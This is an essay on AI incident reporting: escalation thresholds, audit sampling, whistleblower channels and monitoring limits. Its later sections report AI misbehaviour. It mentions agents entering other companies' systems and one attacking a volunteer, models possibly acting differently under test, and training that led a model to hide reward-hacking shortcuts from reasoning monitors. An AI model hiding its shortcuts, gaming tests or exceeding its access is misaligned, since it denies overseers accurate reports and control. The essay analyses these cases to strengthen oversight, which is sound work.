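Some AI incidents may be impossible to undo. For example, a company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Under the standard formula, the more harm a missed threat would do, the weaker the evidence needed to justify an alarm. If an investigation costs $5,000 and prompt action would prevent $10 billion of harm, investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 2 million.

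By itself, this reasoning justifies too many alerts. Almost any odd log entry might have a one-in-two-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, and staff who tried to investigate every one would reach few of the real threats. The argument works better for a short list of especially dangerous events.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose such a list in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Without requiring evidence of harm, they would immediately escalate any case in which a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

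Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation before any harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. The last condition is common with AI. A developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon but never learn whether the user made one.

The other main argument for a low threshold is that developers have reasons to under-report. They see most early warning signs first, and a report may bring bad publicity, an investigation or a fine. Few governments have given them much reason to report despite these risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reports of serious incidents. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. With such weak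 penalties, developers are unlikely to flood officials with reports the way banks do in Takáts's model.

Developers may also be able to influence what counts as an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition that includes near misses and depends on the safety claims a company makes about its system. It acknowledges that companies would then have a reason to make as few claims as possible.

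A lower legal threshold would bring in more reports from honest developers, but dishonest developers could still withhold theirs. Officials also need a way to check whether developers are reporting incidents, and developers need a reason to come forward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses. That could help, but a company might then describe a serious incident as a near miss to qualify.

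### Record widely, escalate narrowly

The two arguments conflict mainly when a single threshold decides both what to record and what to escalate. Sidhu and colleagues describe such a dispute. Dixon and Frase, in a 2025 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want developers to report all incidents and near misses, whereas EU law requires reports only of serious incidents. Wider reporting could reveal harms that look minor individually, but it would burden the officials who read the reports.

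A two-tier scheme can get much of the benefit of wide reporting with less of the burden:

- Developers record every flagged event and near miss in a standard format.
- They escalate an event if it is on a short list of dangerous kinds or if its score passes a strict threshold.
- Independent auditors check a sample of the events that were not escalated.

Recording events widely makes it possible to spot patterns. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping events that share a cause and judging the severity of the group as a whole. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of people an hour. A reviewer who judged each image separately might never escalate the case.

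Records can also show when a persistent problem changes. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A separate alert for each case would be useless to officials. Gomez and colleagues suggest an alert when the rate, severity or distribution of such a harm changes abnormally, much as banks watch for a jump in fraud losses. Detecting these changes requires companies to use the same definitions and collect enough data to know what is normal.

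The researchers tested their escalation scheme on ten incidents. They classed five as needing international coordination and two as needing an alert, and discarded three. The test is useful for finding gaps, but it is little help in estimating how many false alarms the scheme would raise among ordinary events, because almost all the cases were already notable enough to attract public attention.

### A worked example

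Suppose a developer's monitors flag 100,000 events a year, 50 of them serious enough that an outside authority would want to act. The developer escalates the 1,000 events with the highest scores, which include 40 of the serious ones. Investigating an escalated event takes four hours, while an auditor's check takes half an hour. Suppose also that reviewers recognize every serious event they examine. All of these numbers are assumed.

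| Scheme | Events examined | Serious events found, on average | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 100,000 | 50 | 400,000 |
| Escalate 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Escalate 1,000 and audit 2,000 at random | 3,000 | 40.2 | 5,000 |
| Escalate 1,000 and audit 2,000, mostly near the threshold | 3,000 | 41.6 | 5,000 |

Escalating everything would take more than 220 full-time staff, compared with about three for either scheme with an audit. Only 4% of the escalated alerts are genuine, but every escalated alert gets a proper investigation.

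The random audit would probably miss all ten serious events that remain among the 99,000, because a sample of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. If the auditors found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 148 serious events were missed, so the developer might be escalating as few as 21% of the serious ones.

Auditors can do better by concentrating on events that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose 9,000 such events include eight of the ten that the developer missed. If auditors check 1,800 of those and 200 of the others, they have an 83% chance of finding at least one. The 200 still matter because serious events of some new kind might all get low scores, and an audit only near the threshold would never find them.

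Audits are useful mainly for what people learn from a miss. One missed event might reveal a bad exclusion that had also hidden several others. To estimate the detection rate, the developer would do better to plant test cases, as airports do. If the monitors escalated 80 of 100 staged incidents, the true rate for incidents of that kind would probably be between 70% and 90%.

Auditors also need to know that the record is complete, since they cannot sample an event that nobody logged. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Assessors with such access could check the incident record against the original logs. But the pilot is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide might not agree to one.

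Wide recording also puts users' privacy at risk. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes identify users even after a company removes names from the data. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping only a short description of most events and deleting the full conversation after the audit.

Escalation also achieves little if the person who receives the alert doesn't know what to do, as BioWatch's exercises and the Target breach showed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a warning from the Centre for Long Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident. The paper suggests that companies share detailed accident scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and run exercises. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a Chinese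 standards committee has adopted for AI the four phases that China uses for natural disasters, from prevention to recovery.

### A user who describes violence but names no target

Under a strict rule, this user would not be referred to police, just as the Tumbler Ridge attacker was not. Gomez and colleagues' scheme discards that case too, because the AI system might have helped detect the attack but did not cause it. This fits the scheme's purpose, but it shows that a system for AI-caused harm needs a separate route for dangerous users.

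Under the two-tier scheme, the company would record the conversation and have a person review it. It would refer the user to police only if there were other signs of danger, such as access to a gun, repeated planning or a new account opened after a ban. The company can also act without calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It was also working on ways to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. If the alarm is false, for example because the user is a novelist, either step does far less harm than a police visit.

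An audit might not have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI's staff had already debated the case, so a second reviewer applying the same rule might well have reached the same answer. Auditors would have needed the freedom to say the rule was wrong.

Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic made two in six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. These figures don't show which company is more careful, because they cover different users and periods and perhaps reflect very different rules. Police could help by telling companies which referrals proved useful.

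Courts may soon give AI companies a stronger incentive to alert police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a duty to warn police that has never applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). If companies had to pay large damages for failing to warn, they might start reporting users to police even when they believed those users were harmless.

### An agent that crosses a boundary and does no damage

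If an agent enters another company's computers, reads nothing important and leaves, California's harm-based triggers would not cover the incident. The developer should still escalate it quickly, because the same fault may affect thousands of other runs and the next agent might enter a hospital's computers. A prompt report of Anthropic's first break-in could have prevented the others.

When a developer's own controls block an attempt, the developer should record it without alerting officials, unless the agent also tried to hide it. Blocked attempts may be as common as the scans that SOCs block automatically, and officials would learn nothing from most of them. A sudden increase in blocked attempts, or the same attempt by several models, would be worth escalating as a group.

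The boundary between the two tiers is still debatable. Gomez and colleagues list loss of developer control as a reason for immediate escalation, but they give only an alert to a case in which an autonomous coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, so it was unclear whether someone had lost control of it or told it to behave that way. Another assessor could reasonably have escalated the case. A rule based on something easier to observe, such as whether an agent used a system without its owner's permission, would leave less room for disagreement.

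Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses like these in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates governments' reporting rules partly on whether they cover near misses and whether officials publish records of the incidents they handle.

### An employee who reports a concealed incident

An employee may report that managers deleted the records of a serious incident. If the records are gone, no monitor can confirm the report, and an audit of the remaining records would find nothing wrong. The report should therefore go directly to an official or assessor outside the company, separately from monitors' alerts, so that it isn't overlooked among them.

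Such reports are also likely to be rarer and more precise than automatic alerts, because an employee may risk their job by making one. If even one in five were correct, their precision would be five times that of the escalated alerts in the worked example. The employee may still be mistaken, hold a grudge or have seen only part of what happened.

The first response to a report should be discreet and require little effort. Officials could ask for backups, interview others who worked on the system and order the company to preserve its logs. They should require much stronger evidence to accuse anyone in public or restrict a model than to investigate, so that a false report does limited harm.

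Officials should also count reports from employees separately. If employees reveal several incidents that a developer never recorded, the developer's low incident count is evidence of poor reporting rather than safe models.

### Where the comparison with BioWatch and SOCs fails

BioWatch and SOCs mostly watch for attacks by outsiders. An AI developer watches a system it built, with monitors it chose, and often decides whether anyone else hears about the result. An attack that a SOC misses usually harms the SOC's own organization, but a missed AI incident may harm someone other than the developer. Outside audits therefore matter more for AI incidents than for an ordinary SOC.

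Responding to a false alarm about an AI system can also be much less disruptive. A developer can pause a suspicious agent within seconds and restart it later, whereas a city cannot easily close a stadium and reopen it. The threshold for a pause can therefore be far lower than BioWatch's threshold for handing out drugs. This doesn't apply to every response, since withdrawing a model could disrupt the work of millions of people.

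Developers can test AI monitors far more thoroughly than BioWatch can test its collectors. They can place a real model in a staged situation thousands of times and count how often the monitor notices misconduct. But a model, unlike bacteria, might behave differently if it recognizes the test. Developers can partly avoid this problem by running the monitor on records of past misconduct, although that tests only for behavior they have already seen. Monitoring can also fail when the main clue that something has gone wrong is the model's written reasoning and that reasoning looks innocent, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

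Training can cause this problem by accident. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the task, had mistakenly been applied to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

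If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior was getting worse, so a drop in alarms doesn't necessarily mean a drop in events.

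In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such discussion, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

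Anthropic made a similar mistake when it accidentally exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the system that rewarded the model during training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. It makes the absence of suspicious reasoning weaker evidence that the models behaved well, though it does not prove that they learned to hide anything.

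Google could see the problem because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. Developers should likewise count alarms about a model's actions separately from alarms about its reasoning. If alarms about its reasoning fall while alarms about its actions stay the same or rise, the reasoning monitor has probably become less reliable.
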